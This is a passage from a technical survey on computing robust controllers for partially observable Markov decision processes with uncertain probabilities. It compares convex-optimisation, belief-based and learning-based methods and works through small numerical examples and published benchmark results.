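1. Break up large choices. If a state has the actions a, b and c, the agent first decides between a and "b or c", and in the latter case moves to a new state where it decides between b and c.
2. Delay the outcomes. Each action leads with certainty to a new outcome state, and the original uncertain transition starts from there.

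States that had the same observation before the conversion must also have matching observations in their new states, or the agent could use the extra steps to tell them apart. If the agent picks a with probability x and, if not, picks b with probability y, the three original actions have probabilities x, (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y). Suitable values of x and y give any distribution over these actions, so the conversion loses no memoryless policies.

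The guarantee covers only memoryless policies, so the controller's memory has to be built into the states before the conversion. Otherwise the controller could update its memory between the two halves of a single decision, which the original controller couldn't do.

In the converted model, the value constraint of a choice state with successors s₁ and s₂ is

v(s) ≤ x · v(s₁) + (1 − x) · v(s₂)

The value constraint of a choice state contains products but no uncertain probabilities. For expected rewards, the reward is added on the right-hand side. The value constraint of an outcome state contains uncertain probabilities but no policy variables, so the dual applies to it directly. The result is a finite program that allows exactly the same policies and values as the semi-infinite program for the converted model. The only remaining difficulty is the products in the choice states. Separating the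 states would also help if we enumerated corners instead of using the dual, because three outcome states with six corners each would need 18 inequalities instead of 216.

This reformulation makes the model larger. A state with |A| actions becomes |A| − 1 choice states and |A| outcome states, and building the memory into the model multiplies the number of both states and actions. In the spacecraft problem of Cubuktepe and colleagues, going from one memory node to five raised the number of states from 36,048 to 349,480, nearly tenfold. In a version with finer time steps, adding a second node raised it from 108,000 to 342,750.

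## How do convex and sequential convex programming solve it, and how well?

Both convex-optimisation methods start from some policy and replace the products of policy and value variables with simpler expressions that are accurate near that policy. They solve the resulting convex program and repeat from the policy it yields. Suilen and colleagues use expressions that err only on the safe side. Cubuktepe and colleagues use simpler ones that can err in either direction, so they need an exact check to detect the errors.

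### Splitting a product

Write y for the probability of an action and z for the value of its successor. In a reachability specification, the product yz is on the larger side of the value constraint, so a replacement is safe if it never exceeds yz. The convex-concave procedure, a general technique for programs built from differences of convex functions, finds one from the identity

yz = ½(y² + z²) − ½(y − z)²

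When both terms are moved to the other side of the constraint, −½(y² + z²) is concave and ½(y − z)² is convex. A solver can handle the convex term as it is. The procedure replaces y² + z² with its tangent plane at the current values ŷ and ẑ. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so

yz ≥ ŷy + ẑz − ½(ŷ² + ẑ²) − ½(y − z)²

The bound is exact at (ŷ, ẑ), and elsewhere it is too low by half the sum of the two squared steps. For an expected-cost specification, the replacement must never be smaller than the product. The split is then yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²), and the tangent plane again replaces y² + z². (The formula printed in Suilen and colleagues has a sign error. Its first part should be −d(ŷ² + ẑ²), where d is half the transition probability.)

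Any solution of the convexified program also solves the original one, but the convexified program may have no solution when the original does. For example, the memoryless robot at the three junctions succeeds with probability x²(1 − x) if it turns left with probability x. If it has to succeed with probability at least 0.138, then x = 0.6 solves the original program, because it gives 0.144. But starting from x = 0.5, the convexified constraints allow a success probability of at most 0.134, so the convexified program is infeasible.

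### The convex-concave loop

Suilen and colleagues therefore allow violations of the convexified constraints but charge for them. Each round has five steps:

1. Convexify the products around the current policy and values.
2. Add a variable k(s) ≥ 0 to each convexified constraint, which measures by how much it is violated. Minimise f + τ · Σ k(s), where f is the original objective and τ sets the price of a violation.
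3. Write one copy of each constraint for every combination of corners of the uncertainty set, and solve the program with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package.
4. Compute the exact worst case of the resulting policy by robust value iteration. If it meets the specification, return the policy.
5. Otherwise, raise τ unless it has reached its upper limit, and start the next round from the new policy and its exact values.

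In the junction example, with a high penalty on violations, the first round gives x ≈ 0.572, which violates one constraint by about 0.004. An exact check of this policy gives a success probability of 0.140, so the search can stop. The standard convex-concave procedure would continue until all violations disappear.

This shortcut matters because the standard procedure may take exponentially many rounds. The procedure converges once τ is constant, but possibly to a point that violates the constraints, in which case Suilen and colleagues restart from another policy.

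### What the 2020 method could solve

Suilen and colleagues tested memoryless policies on four problems, each with exact probabilities, narrow intervals and wide intervals. They set a time limit of one hour and used a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. In the largest problem, an aircraft has to avoid a collision with an intruder for 40 seconds. The model has 175,861 states and 1,905 observations. An observation is correct with probability 0.95 in the nominal model, which uses exact probabilities. The narrow interval for this probability is [0.90, 0.95], and the wide one is [0.75, 0.95]. The table lists the number of rounds and the solver's time that Suilen and colleagues reported for each required probability of avoiding a collision.

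| Required probability | 0.95 exactly | [0.90, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 rounds, 6 s | 5 rounds, 40 s | 13 rounds, 107 s |
| 0.90 | 5 rounds, 32 s | 26 rounds, 216 s | 59 rounds, 540 s |
| 0.93 | 22 rounds, 137 s | 67 rounds, 637 s | 143 rounds, 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 40 rounds, 274 s | 172 rounds, 1,476 s | no policy found |
| 0.97 | 50 rounds, 340 s | no policy found | no policy found |

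At a requirement of 0.93, a round takes about nine seconds with either interval. The wide interval takes twice as long overall as the narrower one because it needs twice as many rounds. Using intervals instead of exact probabilities lengthens each round from about six seconds to nine.

The number of rounds can also grow sharply in a small model. In a slippery maze with 30 states, a robot has to reach its target at an expected cost of at most 25. The method needed 49 rounds with exact probabilities, 104 with narrow intervals and 2,122 with wide ones. The limit of 25 was deliberately set close to the point where the method stops finding policies.

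The pattern was different for a scheduler of wireless traffic, with 38,719 states and 9,743 possible observations. To keep the expected number of dropped packets at 5 or below, the method took 12 rounds at every level of uncertainty. But each round slowed from 11 seconds to 28 as the uncertainty grew, because Gurobi had more numerical difficulty with the wide intervals.

### Linearising the product

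Cubuktepe and colleagues replace the whole product with its tangent plane:

yz ≈ ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ

All constraints are then linear, including those from the dual, so each round only requires solving a linear program. (The printed constraint multiplies this expression by the action probability a second time, which would make it nonlinear again. The extra factor must be a slip.)

Suppose the current values are ŷ = 0.5 and ẑ = 0.6. At y = 0.7 and z = 0.8 the approximation gives 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.52, while the true product is 0.56. The error is always the product of the two steps, (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ), here 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. If one variable rises and the other falls, the error changes sign and the approximation is too high:

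| New point (y, z) | True product | Tangent plane | Convex-concave bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The tangent plane is exact when only one variable changes, whereas the convex-concave bound loses some accuracy at every step. However, a solution of the linear program may violate the original constraints. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) studies both techniques for parametric models and explains why this is a problem for existing versions of sequential convex programming, which guarantee a correct result only if the starting point already satisfies the constraints. Finding such a point amounts to solving the whole problem.

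### The sequential loop

Cubuktepe and colleagues add three safeguards to the linearisation. Penalty variables keep the linear program feasible, as in the convex-concave loop. A trust region limits how far the next solution may move, because the linearisation error shrinks as the steps get smaller. The algorithm also computes the exact robust value of the new policy before linearising again.

The trust region has a size δ. Each policy variable and each value variable may grow or shrink by at most a factor of δ + 1, so with δ = 1.5 a probability of 0.5 may fall to 0.2 but no further. No action probability can reach zero this way, as the program requires. The loop then works as follows:

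1. Compute the robust value of the current policy from its interval Markov chain. If it meets the specification, return the policy.
2. If the value is higher than the best so far, accept the policy as the new reference point and multiply δ by 1.5.
3. If not, reject the policy, keep the old reference point, and divide δ by 1.5.
4. Linearise around the reference point, using its exact values, and solve the linear program to get the next policy.
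5. Stop when δ falls to 0.0001 or below.

The search starts with a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions, with δ = 1.5 and a penalty weight of 10,000.

One can follow the loop by hand for the robot at the three junctions, with the same requirement of 0.138. The uniform policy succeeds with probability 0.125. It counts as an improvement because it is the first policy, so δ grows to 2.25 before the first linear program.

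| Reference point | δ | New x | Value in the linear program | Exact value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.846 | 0.212 | 0.110 | rejected |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.128 | accepted |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.272 | 0.080 | rejected |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.125 | rejected |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.144 | returned |

Every value from the linear program is above 0.138 and even above 4/27 ≈ 0.148, the most that any policy without memory can achieve here. Without the exact check, the search would have stopped at the first line with a policy worse than the uniform one it started from.

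### What success and failure mean

A policy that passes the check is correct, up to the usual numerical error of the verification program, no matter how the search found it. The check evaluates the policy itself against the original uncertainty set and does not use the linearised constraints or penalties.

In the sequential method, a linear program solution with no violations does not guarantee that the policy meets the specification. The convex-concave loop has conservative constraints, so a solution with no violations is enough there, and the exact check mainly saves time. The sequential algorithm returns its last policy even when the trust region has become too small and the specification is still not met, so users have to check the verified value to see whether it succeeded.

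A failed search proves nothing, because both methods only look near the current policy and can end at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Consider another robot without memory at junctions that look alike. If it goes left first, it has to turn left twice more to reach the goal. If it goes right first, it has to turn right once more and then cross a gap, which works with a probability in [0.8, 0.95]. When the robot turns left with probability x, its worst-case chance of success is

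x³ + 0.8(1 − x)²

The robot's probability of success approaches 1 as x approaches 1. But at x = 0.5 the slope of this function is −0.05, so the linear program lowers x. The slope stays negative as x falls toward 0, where the value approaches 0.8. If the specification requires 0.9, a search from the uniform policy (x = 0.5) therefore fails. A search from x = 0.6 moves to 0.877 and then to 0.972, where the worst-case value is 0.919, so it succeeds after two linear programs.

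Both groups recommend trying another starting policy after a failure. A search can also fail because the controller has too few memory nodes, or because the check allows a fixed probability to vary. Neither method computes an upper bound on what controllers of a given size can achieve, which would be needed to show that none of them works.

### The spacecraft

Cubuktepe and colleagues tested their method on a spacecraft that circles the earth on one of 36 natural trajectories, which it can follow without using fuel. To avoid other objects, it may switch to another trajectory where the two come within 250 kilometres of each other. Switching uses fuel and may put the spacecraft on an unintended trajectory nearby. Its position readings distinguish only 40 locations on each trajectory, which gives 1,440 observations. The probability of a successful switch and the probability of locating the objects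 correctly both lie in [0.50, 0.95].

The four versions of the model differ in how many points they use per trajectory and in the size of the controller's memory:

| Model | Points per trajectory | Memory nodes | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 200 | 1 | 36,048 | 65,263 |
| S2 | 200 | 5 | 349,480 | 698,960 |
| S3 | 600 | 1 | 108,000 | 195,573 |
| S4 | 600 | 2 | 342,750 | 665,073 |

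The task was to maximise the probability of completing an orbit without a close encounter. S1 converged fastest, but after 20 minutes the larger models had produced better policies, and policies with memory were better than those without. In the trajectories plotted by Cubuktepe and colleagues, the spacecraft switches 17 times under the memoryless policy for S1 and 4 times under the five-node policy for S2. The average trajectory length falls from 375 to 188. S1 and S2 describe the same physical situation, so these differences come from the controllers.

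To measure the value of robustness, they also optimised policies for the nominal versions of all four models and evaluated them on the uncertain ones, where none met the objective. The probability of a close encounter was up to 60 percentage points higher than with robust policies, which take the uncertainty into account. The robust policies took roughly ten times as long to compute. A large loss is not surprising with intervals as wide as [0.50, 0.95], and the experiment does not show how much a nominal policy would lose under the narrower intervals that a well-tested system might have.

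For a second task, minimising the fuel needed to complete an orbit, they narrowed the intervals to [0.90, 0.95] and added a penalty of 10,000 newton-seconds for each close encounter. (A newton-second measures the push the engine has to supply.) The expected total, including penalties, was 178 newton-seconds for the policy without memory and 153 for the policy with five nodes, a reduction of 14%. Since every encounter adds 10,000 to the total, the probability of an encounter is at most 1.8% for the first policy and 1.5% for the second.

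For the same task on S3 and S4, robust verification ran into numerical trouble, and Cubuktepe and colleagues report no costs for them. This failure is serious because without reliable verification the method cannot guarantee anything about a policy, however good the policy is.

### The aircraft

The aircraft problem of Cubuktepe and colleagues is larger than the one from 2020, with 476,009 states and 866,889 transitions. It describes the intruder's position and speed relative to the aircraft in two dimensions, in one-second steps. The aircraft can accelerate in both dimensions but can locate the intruder only to within 300 feet. It must reach its target while staying 400 feet away from the intruder. The pilot responds with a probability in [0.70, 0.90].

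The three versions differ in how predictable the intruder is. The probability that it accelerates in a particular direction lies in [0.2, 0.8] in A1, [0.3, 0.7] in A2 and [0.4, 0.6] in A3. The method found a locally optimal policy within minutes in each case. The reported success probabilities are 0.997 for A1, 0.976 for A2 and 0.76 for A3.

These values are probably listed in reverse order. The intervals of A3 lie inside those of A2, which lie inside those of A1, so every policy does at least as well in A3 as in A1 in the worst case. The best possible value must therefore be highest in A3 and lowest in A1. If the printed order were right, the policy found for A1 would guarantee at least 0.997 in A3, yet the search on A3 would have returned a policy that guarantees only 0.76. A local optimum that poor is possible, but less likely than a reversed list. The scale of the published plot fits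 either order, since its probability axis runs from 0.6 to 1.

Whether or not the values are reversed, planning for the wider intervals raised the success probability against the less predictable intruder by at least 0.21. When Cubuktepe and colleagues applied the policy computed for A3 to A1, its success probability was only 0.55. The policy computed for A1 achieved at least 0.76, the lowest of the three values. If the values are indeed reversed, the A3 policy's success probability fell from 0.997 to 0.55 when the intruder was less predictable than assumed.

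### The two methods compared

The 2020 method ran out of memory on every spacecraft model except S1, the smallest, where it found a slightly better policy than the sequential method. But the sequential method's policies for S2, S3 and S4 were better than either policy for S1, so in practice being able to use a finer model or a policy with more memory mattered more than the small advantage on S1.

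The 2020 method also ran out of memory on A1, A2 and A3, so Cubuktepe and colleagues built two coarser aircraft models, A4 and A5, with 18,718 states each. The 2020 method found a slightly better policy on A4 but took longer, while the sequential method found a better policy on A5 in less time. Neither method is clearly better on small models, and the main advantage of the sequential method is that it can handle larger ones.

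A likely reason for the memory failures is that constraints are copied for every combination of corners, which the dual avoids. The number of states alone does not explain the failures, since S3 has 108,000 states, fewer than the 175,861 of the aircraft model that the 2020 method had handled on a computer with the same amount of memory.

### Later solvers

Adding memory nodes cannot make the best available controller worse, since a controller with free memory updates can ignore the extra nodes. The sequential method, however, can return a worse controller when given more memory. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot and colleagues ran it on a smaller aircraft benchmark, and its worst-case cost rose from 116.03 with 3 memory nodes to 157.20 with 16. In a pursuit problem called Evade, the cost rose from 37.98 to 147.39. They suggest that the additional variables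 may lead the search into worse local optima. Their own solver, which trains a recurrent neural network, stayed near 103 on the aircraft benchmark at every memory size, although the sequential method with three nodes did better on one of their four problems. These results are a reason to try several memory sizes with the sequential method and keep the controller with the best verified value.

Another alternative is to follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the controller improve its value fastest. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (Heck, Spel and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute the gradient for a controller in a model with exact probabilities. One system of linear equations gives the value of every state, and another for each parameter gives the effect of changing it. Solving these systems, each with one equation per state,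 avoids computing the very large formula for the success probability as a function of all parameters.

The best of several tested versions of gradient descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and carries over some momentum from earlier steps. It often outperformed both a convex-concave method and a sampling method, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. The comparison involved no uncertainty sets, so it does not show how gradient descent would compare with the sequential method on an uncertain POMDP. In an uncertain POMDP, the function to improve is the worst case over nature's choices, and its gradient can change abruptly where nature's best response changes.

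## What does working with beliefs offer instead?

Convex programming fixes the controller's memory in advance and searches for good rules that use that memory. Belief-based planning has no such limit and chooses actions by computing how much the agent can still achieve from each possible belief. In ordinary POMDPs, such planners can also bound how far their policy may be from the best one. But when the probabilities are unknown, the agent no longer has a rule for updating its belief.

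### Plans as vectors

When all probabilities are known, the current belief and the action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next belief. The POMDP therefore behaves like an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP has infinitely many states, but the best achievable value over a finite number of steps has a finite description.

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor has an accuracy of 0.85, and success earns a reward of 1. Entering is worth 1 if the corridor is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the reverse is true for turning back. Looking once and following the reading is worth 0.85 in both cases. Each plan therefore has a list of values, one per state, called an α-vector. At a belief b, the plan is worth Σ b(s)α(s). If p is the probability that the corridor is clear, the best of these plans is worth the largest of p, 1 − p and 0.85. The graph of this function is flat in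 the middle and rises in straight lines toward both ends, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

A longer plan consists of an action and, for each reading, one of the existing plans to continue with. Hauskrecht's *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 result that the value function stays piecewise linear and convex after any finite number of steps. But the number of vectors can grow from k to |A| · k^|Z| in a single step. With three actions and two readings, three vectors can become 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million. Point-based methods limit this growth by choosing a finite set of beliefs and keeping only the best vector at each one. Every vector they keep is the value of a real plan or a lower bound on it, so the result never overstates what the agent can achieve.

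### What breaks when the probabilities are unknown

One history can be consistent with many beliefs, as in the corridor. Rasouli and Saghafian (2018) show in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that keeping track of all these beliefs is enough to predict the future but not to choose the best action.

For example, suppose a machine breaks overnight with an unknown probability q between 0.2 and 0.6. Its owner earns 10 if it keeps working, but she will not see the machine or the money until later. In the morning, she can take a fixed payment of 4 or a contract that pays 10 if the machine is broken. If she counts only what the morning's choice pays, she should take the 4, because the contract's expected value can be as low as 2. But if she also counts the overnight earnings, her expected total is 10(1 − q) + 4 with the fixed payment, which can be as low as 8, and 10(1 − q)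 + 10q = 10 with the contract, whatever q is.

The set of beliefs doesn't capture this because the value of q that is worst for the contract is good for the night's earnings. Rasouli and Saghafian therefore store, for each possible belief, the lowest expected reward the agent could have earned by the time it reaches that belief. This makes the planner's task much larger, since it now has to work with sets of beliefs and a number for each belief. They reduce the work somewhat by proving that the planner has to consider only nature's choices at the corners of the uncertainty set's convex hull.

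### Robust value iteration

Osogami's method in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* keeps a single belief. It assumes that nature sees the agent's action and then chooses a new P at every step, independently for each state and action, from a convex set. The value with n steps already taken is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ b(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, z | s, a) · Vₙ₊₁(b′)]

The inner sum runs over next states s′ and readings z, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for a, z and the chosen P. Nature minimises present and future reward together. In the machine example, the minimum of 10(1 − q) + max(10q, 4) is 10, which is the correct total.

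Osogami proves that Vₙ is convex in the belief. For a fixed P, it is convex for the same reason as in an ordinary POMDP, but nature then minimises over P, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. The proof uses a minimax theorem to reverse the order of the two choices, so that the agent first commits to a continuation for each reading, possibly a random mixture of plans, and nature then responds. Once the continuations are fixed, nature can minimise separately for each state, so the result is linear in b. The value of the agent's best choice is a maximum of such linear functions, so it is convex. It also follows that nature would gain nothing from seeing the hidden state.

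The mixtures can produce infinitely many vectors, so the value function may be curved instead of piecewise linear. If γ is below 1, each step of the recursion multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge.

The recursion updates the belief with the P that nature actually chose. Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*, read this as assuming that the agent learns P after each step. Osogami's rule for running the policy does not need that information, because it updates the belief as if nature had chosen the worst P.

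This rule can lose the guarantee. Suppose a hidden coin lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent has to guess the result. Nature's best choice is 0.5, so the value is 0.5, and both guesses look equally good at the updated belief. But an agent that always guesses heads wins only 10% of the time if nature chooses 0.1. To guarantee 0.5, the agent has to randomise between the guesses, as the mixtures in the proof allow. An agent that follows such a mixture needs neither nature's P nor an updated belief.

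The point-based version solves one convex optimisation problem for each stored belief and action. The problem is a linear program if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set. The step as printed then keeps a single best vector for each reading, which is unsafe if several are tied. Suppose the coin may also be rigged to land heads every time. At the belief that the coin is not rigged, the step may store "guess heads" with the values 0.5 for the ordinary coin and 1 for the rigged one. If the coin is rigged with probability 0.4, this vector gives a value of 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.7, but nature can limit the agent to 0.5 by giving the ordinary coin a 1/6 chance of heads. Storing the even mixture of both guesses, which is worth 0.5 for either coin, avoids the error.

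Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a small navigation problem. One of two destinations gives a reward of 1, the other gives a penalty of 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1. A sign shows which destination is which. The sign is wrong with a nominal probability of 0.1, but the true error may be larger by a constant factor. Visiting the sign is worth the detour only if it is reliable enough. The planner took 24 seconds to find a policy, which Osogami reports was robust to the sign's error. One problem of this size is little evidence of how the method would perform on larger ones.

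### Less pessimistic models

Chamie and Mostafa's 2018 method makes the same assumptions about nature as Osogami's and searches for actions that are robust across a region of beliefs. Two other approaches drop part of the worst-case view.

Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, scores a policy by a weighted average of its worst and best results, with a pessimism factor as the weight. In numerical experiments, factors strictly between 0 and 1 lost the least reward compared with an agent that knows the true model. Saghafian also proves a bound on that loss. The value function need not be convex in this model, so the usual algorithms work only under extra conditions. A policy can also meet the required score without robustly satisfying the requirement. For example, the corridor policy that acts on one reading succeeds with probability between 0.75 and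 0.90. A pessimism factor of one half gives it a score of 0.825, which is above the required 0.8, although its true probability of success may be 0.75.

Nakao and colleagues let nature choose a probability distribution over the possible P instead of P itself. They limit the average deviation of P from an estimate, so an extreme P can occur only some of the time. The actual P is a random draw from that distribution, and the agent learns it at the end of the step. In their epidemic control example, officials set restrictions before they know how the disease will spread, and later infer the probabilities from data on humidity, travel and changes in the virus.

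Under this assumption a single belief is again enough, and the value function is convex. In simulated epidemics, Nakao and colleagues found that their policies were more robust than ordinary POMDP policies when the assumed distribution was wrong, and less costly than fully robust ones. Adding noise to the revealed probabilities made little difference. But because the value function is convex, learning P can only help the agent, so the computed value may be too high for an agent that never learns it.

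### Barrier certificates

Beliefs can also help to verify safety without computing a value function. Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, use a technique from control theory. They call a belief unsafe if it gives the bad states a probability above λ, and want to show that the agent can't have such a belief at a chosen time t*. The proof is a function B(t, b) with three properties:

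1. B is negative at time 0 for every possible starting belief.
2. B never increases from one step to the next, for any allowed action, reading or transition probability.
3. B is positive at time t* for every unsafe belief.

The first two properties keep B negative throughout the run, so the belief at t* cannot be unsafe. If the designer has already chosen a policy, the second property must hold only for the actions that policy takes at each belief. Otherwise it must hold for all actions, and the proof then applies to every policy.

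Ahmadi and colleagues search for B among polynomials of a fixed degree. Bayes' rule is a ratio of polynomials, so multiplying by the denominator turns each of the three properties into a statement that some polynomial is never negative. Writing that polynomial as a sum of squares is enough to prove the statement, and a convex program can do this.

"Verification and Policy Synthesis for Uncertain Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes" tests this on a rover that has to identify one good and one bad rock on a 4 × 4 grid. The table compares the paper's lower bounds on the belief in the correct answer with the worst values found with the model checkers PRISM and Storm.

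| Belief | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks, step 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Both rocks, step 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| First rock, step 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second rock, step 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The bounds improve with the degree, but these figures do not fit the theorem, which covers every sequence of readings. At each step, some possible reading leaves the belief in the correct answer no higher than before. So if the belief in both rocks were at least 0.73 at step 20 after every sequence, it would also have to be at least 0.73 at step 10, but the model checkers give 0.61 there. The figures probably describe average beliefs.

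The method has other limits. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, and a certificate of higher degree may exist. A certificate covers only the time t*, unless the agent can never leave a bad state. Its condition on beliefs can be too strict, because a rare run of misleading readings may push the belief above λ even when the overall risk is far below it. Ahmadi and colleagues do not compute policies, though they suggest that certificates could be used for that.

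### A finite list of models

The methods so far need convex uncertainty sets or let the probabilities change during the run, so they don't suit a finite list of models where one is true throughout. In 2025, Bovy and colleagues developed exact and point-based algorithms for such a list, which they call a multi-environment POMDP.

They start from the merged POMDP described earlier, which contains a copy of every model and lets nature choose only the starting belief. A fixed policy's expected reward is linear in that belief, so at least one worst-case belief puts all its probability on a single model. The merged problem therefore has the same robust value as the list of models.

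The translation also works in reverse, by treating each possible starting state as a separate model. These models differ only in their first transition. Any disagreement between experts, including one about sensors or rewards, can become a disagreement about transitions, with a polynomial increase in size. One can also move all disagreement into the readings and rewards, but each new state must then include a state for every model, so ten states and five models give 100,000 states.

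The rewards must be allowed to differ in that last translation. Suppose action a earns 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, action b does the opposite, and the agent observes nothing. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. If all models had the same rewards and transitions, an agent without informative readings would never need to randomise. (Experts who supply their own rewards also have to use a common scale, or the worst case will mostly reflect whoever chose the lowest numbers.)

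The merged model has known probabilities, so ordinary POMDP methods can compute its α-vectors. For a finite number of steps, the exact algorithm computes all the necessary vectors, then solves two linear programs. Nature's program finds the starting belief at which the best vector has the lowest value. The agent's program assigns probabilities to the vectors so that their average value at the worst possible start is as high as possible. The two optimal values are equal by linear programming duality. The agent draws one vector at the beginning and follows that vector's plan.

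The robot whose sensor may have crossed wires is a simple example. With one reading, the plan of trusting the sensor has the vector (0.9, 0.1), and the plan of doing the opposite has (0.1, 0.9). In the solution to nature's program, both models are equally likely. The solution to the agent's program is to choose between the plans with a fair coin toss, and both programs give a value of 0.5. Adding the plan that first tests the sensor on a known wall, which has the vector (0.82, 0.82), raises the value to 0.82.

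For discounted rewards without a time limit, Bovy and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a point-based method that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value. Their version, AB-HSVI, works as follows:

1. Set the lower bound from plans that always repeat one action, and the upper bound from an easier problem in which the agent has more information.
2. Use nature's linear program to find the starting belief with the smallest lower bound.
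3. Search forward from that belief. At each step, take the action with the highest upper bound and the reading that leads to the largest remaining gap, then improve both bounds along the way.
4. Stop if the gap at the worst starting belief is below a tolerance ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Ordinary HSVI closes the gap between its bounds at one starting belief, but nature may choose a different one. Moving the search to the current worst belief solves this problem. If the program runs out of time, the lower bound is still valid, because each vector records an action and a next vector for each reading, and an agent that follows these instructions earns at least the vector's value.

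Bovy and colleagues ran AB-HSVI with a one-hour limit and a discount factor of 0.95. In their version of rock sampling, a rover knows where the rocks are and how many are good, but not which ones. Each possible set of good rocks is a separate model. The table shows results for a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock. The second column gives the best value in each model when the rover knows which model is true, and the third gives the lowest value when it plans for the wrong model.

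| Models | True model known | Wrong model assumed | Robust policy | Time for all models separately | Time for robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 | 15.55 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 | 14.17 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 | 14.37 | 44 s | 2,841 s |

Robustness costs the rover a few points, whereas planning for the wrong model costs it nearly everything. The computing time grows quickly, and with five models the program did not converge within the hour. The layout matters too. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, it took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the start and 1,589 seconds when they were far away. Keeping the models as a list was faster than merging them in five of seven cases. (The main text reports the opposite, but the table of computing times and the appendix's discussion agree on this.)

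The second benchmark concerns a population of endangered birds, about which several experts disagree. AB-HSVI solved five of seven problems when the experts disagreed only about the readings, two when they disagreed only about the transitions, and one when they disagreed about both. These problems had at most five states per model, but they were harder than typical ones because Bovy and colleagues generated them at random and looked for difficult cases. In a sample of 100 problems that differed only in the transitions, 65 took less than 30 seconds.

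### Beliefs or finite-state controllers?

The main advantage of belief methods is showing how good a policy is compared with all others. When AB-HSVI stops with a gap below ε, no policy of any size can improve the robust value by more than ε. The convex-optimisation methods give no such bound. However, the comparison holds only under the planner's assumption about nature.

Finite-state controllers scale much better. The largest problem AB-HSVI solved within the hour had 99 states and two models. The sequential convex method handled an aircraft model with 476,009 states, though it sought only a local optimum. A finite-state controller needs only its current node and the latest reading. A belief has one entry for each state, and the planner may have to examine many beliefs.

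The two approaches also cover different specifications. Osogami, Nakao and colleagues, and Bovy and colleagues all maximise expected reward, either over a finite number of steps or with discounting. A designer can maximise the probability of reaching a goal within N steps by giving a single reward of 1 for reaching it. Without a step limit, the convergence proofs need a discount factor below 1, so the expected reward no longer equals the probability of reaching the goal. With a factor of 0.95, reaching the goal after 45 steps counts for about a tenth as much as reaching it at once. The convex-optimisation methods work directly with the probability of eventually reaching a goal and with undiscounted costs.

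The vectors that AB-HSVI produces already form a finite-state controller, with one memory node per vector and rules for moving between nodes. A verifier can evaluate this controller on each model in the list, or on an interval version of the problem, and compute its worst-case probability of reaching the goal. The planner can therefore optimise a discounted reward even if the specification concerns an undiscounted probability, as long as the controller passes this check.

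## Can learned policies be turned into robust controllers with a guarantee?

The search for a controller can use learning because the guarantee comes from the final check. A designer can train a neural network to act, convert it into a finite-state controller, and check that controller against every admissible model. If the training goes badly, the verified value will be poor, but the guarantee still holds.

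The main methods repeat three steps, a pattern that Galesloot and colleagues call pessimistic iterative planning:

1. A learner proposes a finite-state controller.
2. A model checker computes the controller's robust value and finds a model in which it does badly.
3. If the value is good enough, the program returns the controller. Otherwise the learner trains on that model and proposes a new one.

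The learner must not adapt too completely to the latest model. Consider the robot whose sensor may have crossed wires. If the learner kept switching between trusting the reading and doing the opposite, its controller would have a robust value of 0.1 in every round, although choosing by coin toss guarantees 0.5. To avoid this, a method can keep training the same network, change the controller in small steps, or continue to train on the worst-case models from earlier rounds.

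### From a network's memory to memory nodes

Most of these learners are recurrent neural networks. Such a network's memory is a list of numbers, which it updates after each reading and uses to compute action probabilities. The numbers can take infinitely many values, so a verifier can't list all pairs of model state and memory as it can for a finite-state controller. Simulation only estimates the network's value in one model at a time. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that verifying such a policy against a temporal logic requirement is hard in general.

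One can get around this by grouping similar memories into finitely many nodes:

1. Run the network and record its memory after each step.
2. Sort the recorded memories into at most k clusters and choose a representative for each. The clusters become the controller's nodes.
3. For each node and each possible reading, run the network for one step from the representative. The new memory's cluster is the next node, and the network's action probabilities become the controller's.
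4. Remove any nodes that the controller can never reach.

Suppose a network for the corridor robot has a single number as its memory. The number starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each "clear" and goes down by 1 for each "blocked". The robot enters at 2, turns back at −2, and otherwise looks again. At the worst accuracy, 0.75, it succeeds 90% of the time. A controller with three nodes, one each for −1, 0 and 1, reproduces this policy exactly.

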